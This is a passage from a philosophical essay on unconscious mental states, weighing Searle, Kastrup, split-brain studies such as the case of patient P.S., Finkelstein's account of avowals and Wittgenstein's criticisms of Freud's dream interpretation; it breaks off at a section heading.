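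Block thought that few cognitive scientists would mind if Searle refused to call rules of grammar mental. They care whether something in the brain represents the rules. It seems sensible to separate whether a process is mental from whether it represents anything, though Block also thought that Searle's argument would count against representation if it worked. A petrol gauge represents the level in the tank, and nobody needs to understand it as they would a person. If auditory processing represents a delay in a similar way, learning to read it would be a technical achievement.

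Ludwig still accepts the connection principle, but he thinks Searle should have asked what makes an unconscious state *this* person's rather than somebody else's. The philosopher Uriah Kriegel distinguishes the thesis that every intentional state is potentially conscious from the weaker thesis that only a being capable of conscious states can have intentional states at all. Searle could fall back on the weaker thesis, which he supports by arguing that there would be no fact about whether a wholly unconscious creature wanted water or H2O. Even if he is right, a conscious person might have some thoughts that could never become conscious.

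Searle therefore does not prove that permanently closed thoughts don't exist, but he fairly asks anyone who believes in them what makes such a state a thought about one thing and not another. Baron had the same difficulty with his radical lion, whose large brain was full of activity that he could not describe as thinking about anything.

### Experiences that nobody reports

Block also asked Searle how he knew that the deep unconscious was unconscious. In an experiment by James Lackner and Merrill Garrett, people wearing headphones heard different speech in each ear and attended to one side. They could report only superficial features of the speech on the other side, such as whether the voice was male or female. Yet what that voice said affected how they understood ambiguous sentences in the attended ear. They could not report its meaning, but it does not follow that they had no experience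 of understanding it.

Kastrup (2017), in *There Is an ‘Unconscious,’ but It May Well Be Conscious*, bases a general argument on this gap. He calls a mental process conscious if there is something it is like to have it, in Nagel's sense. Following the psychologist Jonathan Schooler, he distinguishes this from *meta-consciousness*, in which a person explicitly notices the experience. To report an itch, I must have the itch and also know that I have it, and Kastrup regards this knowledge as a second experience. The itch must also be connected with the part of the mind that reports it. If I lack the knowledge or the connection is missing, I will say nothing about the itch, just as if I had never felt it. So a psychologist cannot tell from a person's silence whether a process was unconscious or was an experience that the person could not report.

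This much seems right, and it shows that a person may have an experience even when psychologists find no report of it. Kastrup goes further and argues that all mental processes may be conscious, but his evidence for that is mixed.

Kastrup asks readers to notice their breathing, and suggests that they were already feeling the air in their nostrils without knowing it. The example is persuasive, but anyone can report the feeling as soon as they attend to it. Searle similarly thought that someone driving to work "on automatic pilot" was conscious of the road at the edge of his attention, or he would have crashed. Dreams, which Kastrup also cites, show that we can have experiences without reflecting on them. But we know about dreams because people wake up and describe them. Neither of Kastrup's examples resembles the delay between the ears, which people can't become aware of by paying attention.

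Patients with *blindsight* seem to be better evidence. Damage to the main visual area of the cortex leaves them apparently blind in part of the visual field, yet they do much better than chance when asked to guess what is there. Kastrup suggests that they consciously see the objects but don't know that they do. *A little history goes a long way* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) describes how the psychologist Larry Weiskrantz tried to check this by having patients press a key after each guess to indicate whether they had consciously seen anything. He concluded that they were guessing without conscious sight. Later experiments also suggested that blindsight is not just faint normal vision, because patients were worse at detecting objects than their guesses about them would predict. But pressing a key is also a report, so a patient who saw without knowing it would press the same key as a patient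 who saw nothing.

Kastrup relies most on *dissociative identity disorder*, in which a person seems to have several personalities that take turns in control. He mentions a German woman who had some personalities that said they were blind. The electrical brain activity that normally accompanies sight appeared only while a sighted personality was in control. Kastrup cites this to show that the disorder is genuine, and it is hard to see how she could have faked the recordings. But they don't support his further claim that the other personalities remain conscious in the background. If a sighted personality had kept seeing while a blind one was in control, we would expect the usual activity to continue.

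He supports that claim with the case of "Miss Beauchamp", a patient of the American physician Morton Prince. One of her personalities, Sally, maintained that she knew what Miss Beauchamp thought, said, wrote and did as it happened, rather than only remembering it afterwards. Miss Beauchamp had no such knowledge of Sally. If Sally was right, one body had two streams of experience at once. However, a person can easily mistake a memory for something they witnessed as it happened, and Prince had only Sally's testimony. Sally could also report her own experiences, and did, so they were inaccessible only to Miss Beauchamp.

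Kastrup admits that nobody can yet establish with certainty that such parallel streams exist, but says nobody can rule them out either. Better instruments alone would not settle the question. A researcher who wants to detect unreported experience needs some other sign of it, such as an eye movement or a pattern of brain activity, but she normally learns which signs go with experience by asking people what they experienced. If a brain pattern accompanies reported experience, Kastrup can always say that it accompanies only noticing the experience.

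Nagel's Martians would be wrong to conclude that human beings experience nothing just because they could not conceive of what our experience is like, and we might make the same mistake about parts of ourselves. This possibility is a reason to keep an open mind about whether the auditory system experiences anything, but it is not evidence that it does.

### The shovel and the chicken shed

The nearest real case of a mind whose contents the person cannot put into speech comes from *split-brain* patients. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres. The left hemisphere receives visual information from the right of the point a person is looking at, controls the right hand and, in most people, produces speech. The right hemisphere receives visual information from the left and mainly controls the left hand.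 If a researcher flashes a picture on one side too briefly for the eyes to move, it reaches only one hemisphere at first, and after the operation the corpus callosum can no longer carry it to the other.

Weber State University's *An Experiment with a Split-Brain Subject* summarises the best-known result, from the American neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga. A patient saw a chicken's foot on the right and a snow scene on the left. He then chose from cards visible to both hemispheres. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left to a shovel, which goes with snow. When the researcher asked why his left hand had chosen the shovel, the patient answered at once that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His speaking hemisphere had received no information about the snow, and his explanation used only what that hemisphere had received. Gazzaniga attributed such explanations to an "interpreter"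 in the left hemisphere.

Another patient, P.S., did something similar when researchers flashed his right hemisphere an instruction to stand up. He stood, and when they asked him why, he said, "Oh, I needed to stretch." LeDoux, Michel and Lau call this pure confabulation, and report a suggestion that it relieved the discomfort of finding his body doing something he had not decided to do. Searle describes a similar case, in which a man crawls around the floor because a hypnotist earlier told him to, but says he may have lost his watch there. People with intact brains who are not under hypnosis also invent reasons for what they do.

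These patients' explanations are mistaken but easy to understand. The patient who chose the shovel had no access to the real reason for his choice, but he would have understood it immediately if someone had told him about the snow scene.

### What P.S. spelled

The patient who pointed to a shovel could not say what he had seen on his left, and researchers could learn little about his right hemisphere beyond what such choices showed. They could learn much more from P.S., a right-handed boy who had had severe convulsions at about age two. Surgeons cut his corpus callosum in January 1976. In *A Divided Mind*, LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977) found that he could read with either hemisphere. Only the left could speak, but the right could answer by spelling words in Scrabble letters with his left hand.

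P.S. sat about a metre from a screen and looked at a dot in the middle. The examiner asked a question aloud with the key words missing, such as "Who blank?", and then flashed "are you?" to the left of the dot for 100 to 150 milliseconds. P.S. could not say what the words had been, which the researchers took as confirmation that his speaking hemisphere had not received them. He then spelled "Paul", mostly with his left hand. He answered other questions the same way, giving "Liz" as his favourite girl, "car" as his favourite hobby and "Sunday" as the next day. Asked for his favourite person, he spelled "Henry Wi Fozi", an attempt at the name of Henry Winkler, the actor who played Fonzie on television.

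When the missing word was "job", he spelled "automobile race". But in conversation he often said he was going to be a draftsman, and he said so again shortly after the session. So he seems to have had an ambition that he could express by spelling but not in speech.

The researchers also asked each hemisphere to rate words. In one session P.S. pointed to a number from 1 for "good" to 7 for "bad", and he consistently rated words more negatively when they were flashed to his right hemisphere. About a month later he rated how much he liked sixteen words of personal importance on a five-point scale. The two hemispheres gave the same rating for twelve of them, and differed by more than one point only on "dope". P.S. was calm and friendly on the day the ratings agreed and hard to manage on the day they didn't. The researchers wondered whether the disagreement had caused his bad behaviour, but with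 only two days to compare, the behaviour might equally have caused the disagreement, or the two might have coincided by chance.

The answers are more ordinary than we would expect if a hidden part of the mind were like a talking lion. The examiners understood "automobile race" at once, without a theory or a translator, as they would have from any other boy who liked cars. LeDoux and colleagues say that the similar ratings in the second session are unsurprising, since the hemispheres share the same life experiences. They had the same body, parents and girlfriend. If Wittgenstein's lion baffles us because it lives so differently from us, no comparable difference separated the two sides of P.S.

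However, the researchers stress that this patient's right hemisphere had more language than anyone had seen in another split-brain patient, and that he shows what is possible rather than what is typical. When the right hemisphere had little language, they found no evidence that it was conscious. They suggest that the richer kinds of consciousness may require language. Kastrup would say that those patients may simply have had no way of telling anyone.

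Actions can supply some of the missing evidence. The psychologist Michael Miller told UC Santa Barbara's news service that if you put a comb in a split-brain patient's left hand and tell him to use what is there, he will run it through his hair. The patient evidently recognises the comb in some sense, and we easily understand what he does with it, though he has said nothing about it.

The case of P.S. does not settle whether Searle or Kastrup is right. Searle could say that the ambition to race cars was a thought that surgery had cut off from speech, which is the kind of blockage he allows for. Kastrup could say that the right hemisphere was conscious of it all along. They could agree that it was a mental state, and it had a form that P.S. could spell out in Scrabble letters. He could not have spelled out the comparison of the images in his two eyes, so we can't learn anything about that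 process from his case or from their agreement.

### One subject or two?

If the ambition was a mental state, who had it? One answer is that Paul had two ambitions and could voice only one of them. Another is that two conscious subjects shared his skull, and the one who spoke knew no more about the other's plans than he might have known about a brother's. On the second answer, the speaker's failure to report the ambition was not a failure of self-knowledge, because the ambition belonged to the other subject.

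For decades, many researchers took split-brain patients as evidence that one brain could hold two conscious subjects. *Split brain* (Pinto, Neville and colleagues, 2017) challenged this view with extensive tests of two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. As earlier work would predict, the patients could not compare things on the left of the visual field with things on the right. But they could tell whether anything had appeared anywhere in the field, and could identify and locate it well above chance. They could do all this aloud or with either hand. The researchers concluded that perception was divided but that each patient was still one conscious person.

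Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) defended a different explanation, *cross-cueing*, in which one hemisphere picks up clues from behaviour the other produces. For example, a slight turn of the head towards a picture might be enough for the speaking hemisphere to say that something was there. The patients had also had their operations decades earlier, and according to the magazine Discover, the researchers themselves accepted that the brain might find ways to reconnect information over that time.

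A later experiment from the same side of the dispute, *Visual integration across fixation*, found that a split-brain patient no longer combined visual information from the two sides automatically but could still do so deliberately. The patient was unaware that the automatic process had failed. The paper takes this to mean that unconscious processing is split while the conscious mind remains whole. The case also illustrates how little a person may notice when a process they never had access to stops working.

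Recent tests of new patients in Germany support the older view. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, examined three people with a completely cut corpus callosum and one, BT, who had kept about a centimetre of it at the back. One of the three, a woman known as TJ, could point out where someone had touched her hand in all 26 trials when she answered with the same hand. When she had to show the matching place on the other hand, she managed 4 out of 30, no better than guessing. She insisted she felt nothing when the researchers put an object in her left hand, though the touch test had shown the hand was not numb. When her right hand could not arrange coloured blocks to match a pattern, she said something was wrong with her vision. Her left hand then did most of the patterns quickly and correctly.

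BT behaved like someone who had never had the operation. He matched touches across his hands in all ten trials, and in nine trials out of ten he could say whether the same number of fingers was held up on his left and right. The researchers had expected him to fail the touch test because they thought the surviving fibres carried mainly visual information. They suggest that his brain had reorganised in the six years since his operation. Santander, Bekir and colleagues found in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* that activity in the two hemispheres remained widely coordinated in patients with partial cuts and was badly disrupted only after complete ones.

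The bedside tests were short, and some failures are less clear than others. One patient, NR, named three out of five objects in his left hand while blindfolded. The researchers counted this as chance performance because they set the chance of a lucky answer at one in five and ran only five trials. But it is not easy to name three household objects by luck. NR also copied the block patterns perfectly with both hands, perhaps because he had practised similar tasks.

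The two sides met at a symposium in March 2026. According to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), the Dutch neuropsychologist Edward de Haan reported that the patients in the 2017 study responded equally well with either hand or aloud, even when they were highly confident. He took their confidence as a sign that they were conscious of what they had seen. Miller had tracked the eyes of some of the German patients during a computerised version of the 2017 task, and found no indication of unified control. Eye-tracking matters because a patient who glances sideways lets both hemispheres see the picture.

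The neuroscientist Christof Koch argued at the same symposium that the cut might at some point turn one mind into two. He relied on *integrated information theory*, which identifies consciousness with a measure of how strongly the parts of a system affect one another. This measure falls for the whole brain as the surgeon cuts, and the theory implies that there are two minds once it drops below the value for a single hemisphere. Severing a few more fibres could be enough to cross that threshold. Koch thinks that BT, with his remaining centimetre, still has one mind.

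That prediction fits the results, but all these tests measure whether information gets from one hemisphere to the other. A single subject might fail to combine two things he was aware of, and two subjects sharing a brain might pass by cueing each other. So researchers could agree on what every patient can do and still disagree about whether each patient is one subject or two.

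## How does understanding one's own unconscious state differ from inferring it?

Suppose the split-brain patient who chose a shovel later watches a film of his experiment. He sees the snow scene flash on the left and concludes that it explains his choice. He is right, but he has learned this the same way anyone else watching the film would. People can also learn about their own unconscious wishes and emotions by collecting evidence. Looking first at how they talk about their conscious feelings helps show what they might still be missing.

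### Saying that it hurts

In PI §244, Wittgenstein asks how words come to refer to sensations, and offers one possibility. A child hurts himself and cries, and adults teach him exclamations and later sentences. Eventually he says "My knee hurts" instead of just crying. When an imagined questioner asks whether "pain" therefore means crying, Wittgenstein answers that the words replace the crying and do not describe it. Philosophers call a statement like the child's an *avowal*. It expresses his pain, and he can make it without first observing anything in himself.

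*Expression and the Unconscious* (Feyaerts and Vanheule, 2017) contrasts this account with *detectivism*, the view that people can say what they feel because they have a special way of finding out. Someone has to look at a room before describing it, but nobody inspects a headache before complaining of it. In PI §585, Wittgenstein points out that a person who says "I hope he'll come" when alone is surely not giving himself a report.

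Detectivists also have to explain why this kind of detection so rarely fails. We can misperceive anything we can perceive, yet it makes little sense to say "I have a pain in my back, but I'm not sure." This argument is strong for pain but weaker for emotions, since people sometimes wonder whether they are angry or only tired.

Wittgenstein's account of avowals fits his remark that I can know what someone else is thinking but not what I am thinking. It also explains why people are usually the best authorities on their own feelings. Only I can express my pain, much as only I can blush with my embarrassment. Feyaerts and Vanheule add that this authority is limited, because statements like "I felt sad during that film" and "I'm a hopeless neurotic" do not express the states they mention. The speaker may well be wrong about those states, and a friend may know better.

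A common objection is that moans are neither true nor false, while "I'm in pain" can be a lie. The sentence can also serve as a premise, as when someone reasons that if he is in pain, he ought to see a doctor. But a sentence can both express a state and say something true or false about the speaker. Feyaerts and Vanheule compare shouting "I really hate your guts" to throwing plates, which is a good comparison as long as we remember that the shouted words can be false.

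### Max and his mother

The American philosopher David Finkelstein uses this account of avowals to explain what makes a mental state unconscious. He imagines a man called Max, who keeps forgetting to collect his mother at the airport and correctly infers from this that he is angry with her. Max knows about his anger, but it remains unconscious because he cannot express it merely by ascribing it to himself. When he says "I'm angry with my mother", he expresses only his belief about why he keeps forgetting.

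Finkelstein defines a mental state as conscious if the person who has it can express it merely by self-ascribing it, and unconscious if they cannot. This differs from the usual idea that an unconscious state is one its owner doesn't know about. Feyaerts and Vanheule, who draw on Finkelstein, likewise describe an unconscious belief or fear as something that "I, qua speaker, seem unable to do".

The words alone do not show which kind of statement a person is making. If Max's cousin reads "I'm angry with my mother" in an email, she can't tell whether he is expressing his anger or reporting a conclusion. She might find out by asking how he knows. Max would mention the missed flights. A man who was consciously angry would find the question odd or tell her what his mother had done.

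Suppose Max says "I must be unconsciously angry with her" in a clipped voice, and everyone in the room can hear the anger. This doesn't make his anger conscious under the definition, even though he has ascribed it to himself and expressed it at the same time. The definition requires that he be able to express the anger merely by ascribing it to himself, and here his tone expresses it. He would have expressed it just as well by saying "Her flight lands at six" in the same voice.

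Conscious anger also usually responds more to a person's beliefs than Max's does. If he were consciously angry because his mother had sold the family piano, he would probably calm down on learning that she had only lent it to a neighbour. But if he has merely inferred his anger, he may not know what it is about. He may decide that his mother has done nothing wrong and still forget her again in March. His anger is then cut off from his beliefs, rather like the states that Stich called subdoxastic. This is only a difference of degree, since conscious anger can also survive the discovery that it was unjustified.

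On Finkelstein's view, a dog's desires are neither conscious nor unconscious, because the distinction applies only to creatures that can ascribe mental states to themselves. Similarly, nobody calls a kitten illiterate for being unable to read. A dog that scratches at the door because it wants to go out can't ascribe that desire to itself, but this doesn't make the desire unconscious under Finkelstein's definition. The scratching expresses the desire, and the dog can't make any statement about itself that would fail to express it.

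Finkelstein's definition leaves open whether dogs feel anything, which is Nagel's separate question of whether there is something it is like to be a dog. The definition does have the odd consequence that a lion that learned to talk could then have unconscious wishes for the first time. We might find such a lion hard to understand partly because it was wrong about itself.

### Being told and seeing for oneself

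Freud knew that patients could be in Max's position. In a passage that Spiegel (2026) quotes in *Two Types of Philosophical Therapy*, Freud says that simply telling a patient what a symptom means has no effect. The patient has learned something new, yet "he knows it just as little as he did". Freud thought the knowledge had to rest on a change within the patient, which took psychological work to bring about.

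Freud nevertheless described this change in a way that Wittgenstein's account of avowals rules out. In 1915, he compared consciousness of one's own mental processes to perception of the outside world through the sense organs. On that model, Max fails to see something in himself, and he needs to see it more clearly. (Freud's distinction between thing-presentations and word-presentations gave him another explanation, that the right words had not yet joined the unconscious idea.) But if Finkelstein is right, seeing it more clearly would only give Max more evidence for what he already believes.

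Backström (2014), in *Wittgenstein and Psychoanalysis*, gives an example much like Max's. A father has treated his daughter condescendingly while believing he was being kind. After talking to his analyst, he tells his daughter he now realises that he "must" have been condescending. Backström thinks the father is still keeping his distance, because he talks about his own attitude as if he could only infer it. Real insight would take the form of longing for her forgiveness, and people asking forgiveness say what they did, without a "must".

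The word "must" does seem to give the father away. But Backström's account of real insight doesn't cover every case. A proud man may see exactly how he has treated his daughter and still not want to be forgiven. Max might come to feel his anger fully and still think that his mother deserved it.

Being able to avow a state is not enough for understanding it either. The man who is angry about his brother's wedding can avow his anger, which Max cannot do, but he doesn't know why he is angry. Max might learn from old letters exactly what his mother did to make him angry and still be unable to express the anger by talking about it. Someone who fully understood their own anger could both avow it and make sense of it.

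### The lion that psychoanalysts can understand

Psychoanalysts claim to help people like Max by interpreting what they say and do. Wittgenstein's lion remark was about understanding others, but *Wittgenstein and Psychoanalysis* (Dolar, 2014) adapts it to describe psychoanalysts' basic assumption that the unconscious is a speaking lion we *can* understand.

Dolar also finds the idea of a lion inside us in Wittgenstein's own work. He quotes the remark that I can know what someone else is thinking but not what I am thinking, and infers that if anything is impenetrable, it is my own interior. He writes that there is "a share of speaking lion lurking from within". He adds that, for Wittgenstein, this lion exists only because we misuse grammar by mistaking expressions for descriptions and then imagining an inner object for them to describe.

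This inner lion has little to do with the unconscious. In his remark, Wittgenstein is discussing ordinary conscious thoughts, and he does not claim that they are hard to make out. Someone who stopped making the grammatical mistake would be rid of the lion, but correcting that mistake would not end Max's anger with his mother.

Dolar's comparison between the unconscious and a speaking lion depends more on Wittgenstein's discussion of rules. In PI §185, a teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil does so up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008 and so on. When the teacher objects, the pupil insists that he has been going on in the same way. Wittgenstein suggests that the pupil may naturally take the order to mean "Add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000". Dolar concludes that someone who appears to break a rule may be following another one. He thinks psychoanalysts approach slips, jokes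 and dreams the same way. For example, Max's forgetting looks like ordinary carelessness until somebody notices that he has never forgotten to collect anyone else.

The French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan held that the unconscious is "structured like a language". According to Dolar, this implies that the unconscious follows rules, though the rules vary from case to case and the speaker does not know them. He calls it a strange kind of private language. Only Wittgenstein's diarist was supposed to be able to understand the sign "S", but people need help to understand even their own unconscious language.

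*Wittgenstein and Lacan Reading Freud* (Benvenuto, 2018) discusses one of Freud's best-known attempts to decode such a language. A young man quoting a line of Virgil to Freud left out the Latin word *aliquis* ("someone"). Freud asked him to say whatever the word brought to mind. The man split it into *a* and *liquis*, thought of liquids, then of saints, and then of a saint's blood in Naples that is said to liquefy every year. He finally admitted he was afraid that his Italian girlfriend had missed her period.

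If Freud read the slip correctly, the young man's unconscious language was not private in Wittgenstein's sense, since someone else could learn it. But it is hard to say what would make a reading correct. In PI §201, Wittgenstein points out that we can make any course of action agree with some rule. An ingenious analyst could therefore find a rule that fits any series of slips, and the fit would not show that the patient had been following it. With ordinary rules, people settle such questions through a shared practice of teaching and correcting one another. Wittgenstein denies in PI §199 that a rule could be followed by only one person and only once. Dolar suggests that the unconscious may be such a case, except that the single occasion keeps repeating itself, but this does not explain what would count as getting the rule wrong.

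Dolar does not think the purpose of analysis is to find the rule, however. Once an analyst has stated the rule, it becomes public and no longer governs the unconscious. He thinks consciousness can always recover hidden *content*, even if it is shocking. But when the young man's memory failed in the middle of a line, the interruption itself opened a gap that we cannot absorb into the rest of what we mean. Dolar follows Lacan, who said that providing meanings was only a prelude to reducing them to the senseless chain of words that governs the patient's behaviour. In the young man's case, that chain might be the run of sounds from *aliquis* to "liquid", rather than the story about his girlfriend.

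Dolar ends by asking, "If the unconscious could speak, could we understand it?" He answers that it never stops speaking and that we can understand it, but "understanding is not the name of the game". We lose it when we understand it, because we turn it into ordinary meaning.

Part of this seems to be true by definition. If everything we understand stops counting as unconscious, we can never understand the unconscious, though we can still understand thoughts that used to be unconscious. Dolar also makes an empirical claim, that the unconscious persists however often analysts interpret it. His evidence is that Freud's famous cases have become common knowledge without putting an end to the unconscious. This is weak evidence, because interpreting a slip may well change the person who made it without changing people who later read about it in a newspaper.

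### Who is speaking?

When Dolar writes that the unconscious speaks, he uses "unconscious" as a noun, and Feyaerts and Vanheule think the confusion starts with that noun. If we say that Max is *unconsciously* angry, we mean something definite about Max, but if we say that his unconscious is angry, we seem to have discovered somebody else. They cite Wittgenstein's joke about a language in which people say "I found Mr. Nobody in the room" when the room was empty, which would create strange philosophical problems about who Mr. Nobody is.

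They also use an argument from the French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre. Freud explained self-deception by dividing the mind, so that one part could lie to another. Sartre replied that this gives us "a lie without a liar". Freud's explanation tells us no more than we already knew, because it ascribes what the person did to something inside them.

The argument is compatible with minds having parts, and split-brain patients such as P.S. may really have a second subject. But nothing in Max's story suggests one. If his forgetting expresses anger, it is Max's anger, and he is the one who has to apologise to his mother. This is a serious difficulty for comparing the unconscious to a lion, because the comparison treats a man's failure to speak for himself as a failure to understand another creature.

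Wittgenstein regarded talk of unconscious thoughts as harmless in principle. *now i know what i feared* (2017) reprints a passage from the *Blue Book*, the notes he dictated to his Cambridge students in 1933–34. In it, he imagines that people find it practical to call painless tooth decay "unconscious toothache". Nothing would be wrong with the expression, since they could always translate it back into ordinary language, but it might mislead them by suggesting an ache that nobody feels. He says psychoanalysts speak of unconscious thoughts in just this sense.

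Comparing unconscious anger to an unfelt toothache is a little unfair. A decaying tooth that doesn't hurt has none of the usual effects of toothache, and the person can chew on it comfortably. Max's anger does have some of the usual effects of anger. He left his mother standing at the airport, as an angry person might. So there is a better case for saying that Max is angry without feeling it than for saying that the person with the tooth is in pain without feeling it.

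### What Wittgenstein held against Freud

Wittgenstein doubted that Freud had found the hidden meanings he claimed. He discussed this with Rush Rhees between 1942 and 1946, and Syrigos examines Rhees's notes in detail in *Wittgenstein on Freud's Interpretation of Dreams*. One of Wittgenstein's complaints was that Freud never shows how we know "where to stop". A dreamer can produce associations indefinitely, and Freud sometimes treats an interpretation as right because it satisfies the patient, but at other times lets the doctor overrule them.

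Freud had replied to a similar worry by comparing a dream to a jigsaw puzzle, which we know we have solved when every piece has its place and the picture makes sense without gaps. This answer is weak because the number of pieces isn't fixed. The patient supplies new ones by free association, and the analyst can ask for more until the picture is complete. Wittgenstein told Rhees that when something preoccupies a person, their associations will lead back to it wherever they begin. The young man who was afraid that his girlfriend was pregnant might have arrived at that fear from almost any word in Virgil.

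Wittgenstein also accused Freud of confusing reasons with causes. If a woman says she left a party early to catch her train, her word normally settles why she left. But if her doctor says that her new glasses are causing her headaches, her agreement doesn't show that he is right. A better test would be for her to go without the glasses for a week. Freud relied on his patients' agreement, as if asking for their reasons, but claimed to have discovered causes, as a scientist does. Benvenuto applies the objection to the young man's slip. Freud showed that the missing word could be connected with the young man's worry, but not that the worry had made him forget it.

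In *Through the Psychoanalytoscope*, a review of the French philosopher Jacques Bouveresse's *Wittgenstein Reads Freud*, Cioffi thinks that Wittgenstein went too far when he said that "a cause is found experimentally". No experiment could show that the Count of Monte Cristo hounded his old enemies out of vengeance and not idle malice, yet readers of the novel don't doubt it. Bouveresse objects that solving a puzzle always falls short of proof. Cioffi answers with Miss Havisham from *Great Expectations*, who wears a wedding dress and only one white shoe. Once we learn that she was dressed like this years earlier, when she suffered a terrible shock, we accept that the shock explains her habits. In Cioffi's view, Freud's explanations fail because they are much worse than this one, not because he did no experiments.

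Wittgenstein thought that people accepted Freud's explanations because they were charming. Freud traced anxiety back to the anxiety of being born, and Wittgenstein said this explanation had the attraction of a myth, which presents what happens now as a repetition of something that happened long ago. Freud liked to say that people resisted his ideas. Wittgenstein replied that if people are disinclined to accept an explanation, they are very probably also inclined to accept it. They feel an urge to say, "Yes, of course, it must be like that." Backström's father, who was also convinced by an explanation of himself, gave himself away with the same word, "must."

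Freud's theory that every dream fulfils a wish gave Wittgenstein another reason for doubt. Freud thought most of the dreams he discussed were disguised, because a censor in the mind keeps the forbidden wish from appearing openly. Wittgenstein objected that the dreamer then hallucinates something other than what he wished for, so the dream does not fulfil the wish. Freud's comparison of the dreamer to a political writer who gets round the censor by hinting does not answer this objection. A writer who hides an insult in an animal fable has still delivered it, but his satisfaction depends on knowing what the fable means, while the dreamer does not understand his dream.

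Freud also believed that some objects in dreams regularly stood for the same thing, top hats for the phallus and tables for women. Wittgenstein accepted that there was something like a language of dreams. At an exhibition in Vienna he had seen a painting called *Visit*, of two men in top hats sitting in a bare room, and had said at once that it was a dream. He found it perfectly natural for a table to symbolise a woman, but he denied that a table in a dream always does so. Syrigos explains that this follows from Wittgenstein's general view that a word's meaning depends on how people use it. If a man who hires out formal clothes dreams of a top hat, for example, it may well represent only a top hat.

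### A disciple of Freud

Wittgenstein nevertheless told Rhees that he was a "disciple" and "follower" of Freud. He gave his friend Maurice Drury a copy of *The Interpretation of Dreams* and said that when he first read Freud he had thought, "Here at last is a psychologist who has something to say." But he also warned that Freud was full of "fishy thinking", and Cioffi quotes him calling psychoanalysis "a foul and dangerous practice". Sass (1998), in *Surface and Depth*, concludes that Wittgenstein was ambivalent about psychoanalysis.

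Harcourt, in *Wittgenstein vs Freud*, suggests that Wittgenstein could follow Freud while remaining deeply sceptical of Freud's understanding of his own theories. Syrigos compares Wittgenstein's admiration for Freud with his admiration for Copernicus and Darwin, whom he valued for "a fertile new point of view" more than for a correct theory. These explanations are compatible, and they would let someone learn from Freud's interpretations without believing that every dream fulfils a wish. But neither explains what Wittgenstein took from Freud for his own work.

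Spiegel argues that Wittgenstein took a method from psychoanalysis. In a typescript, Wittgenstein wrote that his way of doing philosophy resembled psychoanalysis, because "a simile at work in the unconscious is made harmless by being articulated". For instance, someone may think of the mind as an inner room without noticing that this is a comparison. Once they put it into words, they can ask whether it is a good one. Spiegel repeats a report that 72 of the 140 pages Wittgenstein submitted when he applied for a professorship in 1939 were about the likeness between philosophy and psychoanalysis.

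Backström finds a deeper connection in the idea of repression. Wittgenstein wrote that the difficulty of understanding an important subject often lies in the will, not the intellect, because people do not want to see what is obvious. Freud likewise described his patients' ignorance of themselves as a kind of not wanting to know. Backström adds that it makes no sense to say someone is repressing hostility if it never shows in anything they say or do. Repressed feelings are therefore open secrets, which other people may notice first. Max's mother, for example, has probably been wondering about him for some time.

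Wittgenstein also made the patient's agreement part of his own method. He wrote that we can convict someone of a mistake in their thinking only if they acknowledge our description as the right expression of what they felt, and added "Psychoanalysis" in brackets. His account of avowals helps to reconcile this with his criticism of Freud. People have authority over what expresses their thoughts, so it makes sense to ask them whether they were thinking of the mind as a room, but they have no similar authority over what caused a dream.

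Agreement can mean two things. Max agrees that he is angry because he finds the evidence convincing, and his agreement is no better evidence than his cousin's would be. If he one day said "Yes, I *am* angry with her" as an avowal, we would have much better reason to believe it. But a charming explanation can also produce a feeling of recognition, and the patient may not be able to tell this feeling from actual recognition.

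### Finding a meaning or supplying one

If an interpretation enables someone to say what they feel, the analyst may have helped them express a feeling they already had or given them a new one. Wittgenstein's remarks on dreams provide some support for both views.

Wittgenstein compared a puzzling dream to a painted hand, part of a face and some odd shapes, surrounded by blank canvas. If we paint an arm and a body leading up to the hand, the shapes make sense, and we say that we see why they are arranged as they are. In the same way, an interpretation gives a dream new surroundings, and he says that the dreamer in a sense dreams it again.

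Syrigos takes this to mean that interpretation transforms the dream, because the completed picture is no longer the same picture. Benvenuto makes a similar point with inkblots. A person who sees a rabbit in a blot may learn something about themselves, but whoever made the blot was not drawing a rabbit. Dolar welcomes the change, because he thinks psychoanalysis should transform what it interprets.

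On this view, several completions of the canvas could be equally good. One analyst might paint a man waving goodbye, and another a man hailing a taxi. The patient could choose whichever helped most, but neither would be the truth about the dream. The treatment could still have value. Wittgenstein allowed that when people accept such an explanation, certain things may seem much clearer and easier for them.

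But a scrap of canvas can also be cut from a larger painting. In that case there was an arm, and we can paint it correctly or incorrectly even if the rest of the picture is lost. Miss Havisham's clothes are like this scrap. She put on the dress and one shoe for her wedding long before anyone tried to explain her, so the explanation identifies something that really happened and is more than a helpful way of looking at her clothes.

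Wittgenstein suggested a way to test whether a dream is a fragment of something larger. An analyst who has read a report of the dream might predict that the dreamer could be brought to recall certain memories, and the prediction might turn out to be false. Wittgenstein said that this could be called a scientific treatment of the dream. Syrigos doubts that the test would be easy to carry out, because people may unintentionally alter their reports to make them more meaningful. Wittgenstein himself warned that the memories might be partly due to the analyst. The test would be more convincing if the analyst wrote the prediction down without telling the dreamer, and somebody else could confirm that the remembered event happened.

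An interpretation can also be partly right and partly invented. Suppose that after a year of analysis Max tells his mother, "I was furious when you moved to Spain", without thinking of the flights he missed. He can now express his anger, so by Finkelstein's definition it has become conscious. His analyst cannot have supplied all of it, because Max was forgetting his mother at the airport long before the analysis began. It is less clear that the anger was about Spain from the start. If he began forgetting her soon after she moved, and remembered her whenever she talked of coming home, that would be good evidence that it was. Without such evidence, his sincerity shows what he is angry about now, but not what he was angry about when he first forgot her.

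## How much of their own processing can people report?

Nobody can go back and find out why Max first forgot his mother at the airport, but in an experiment, psychologists can arrange what influences a choice and then ask the person to explain it. People in such experiments have repeatedly given sincere explanations that were wrong, although some recent experiments suggest that people can know a good deal about how they choose.

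### The stockings on the right

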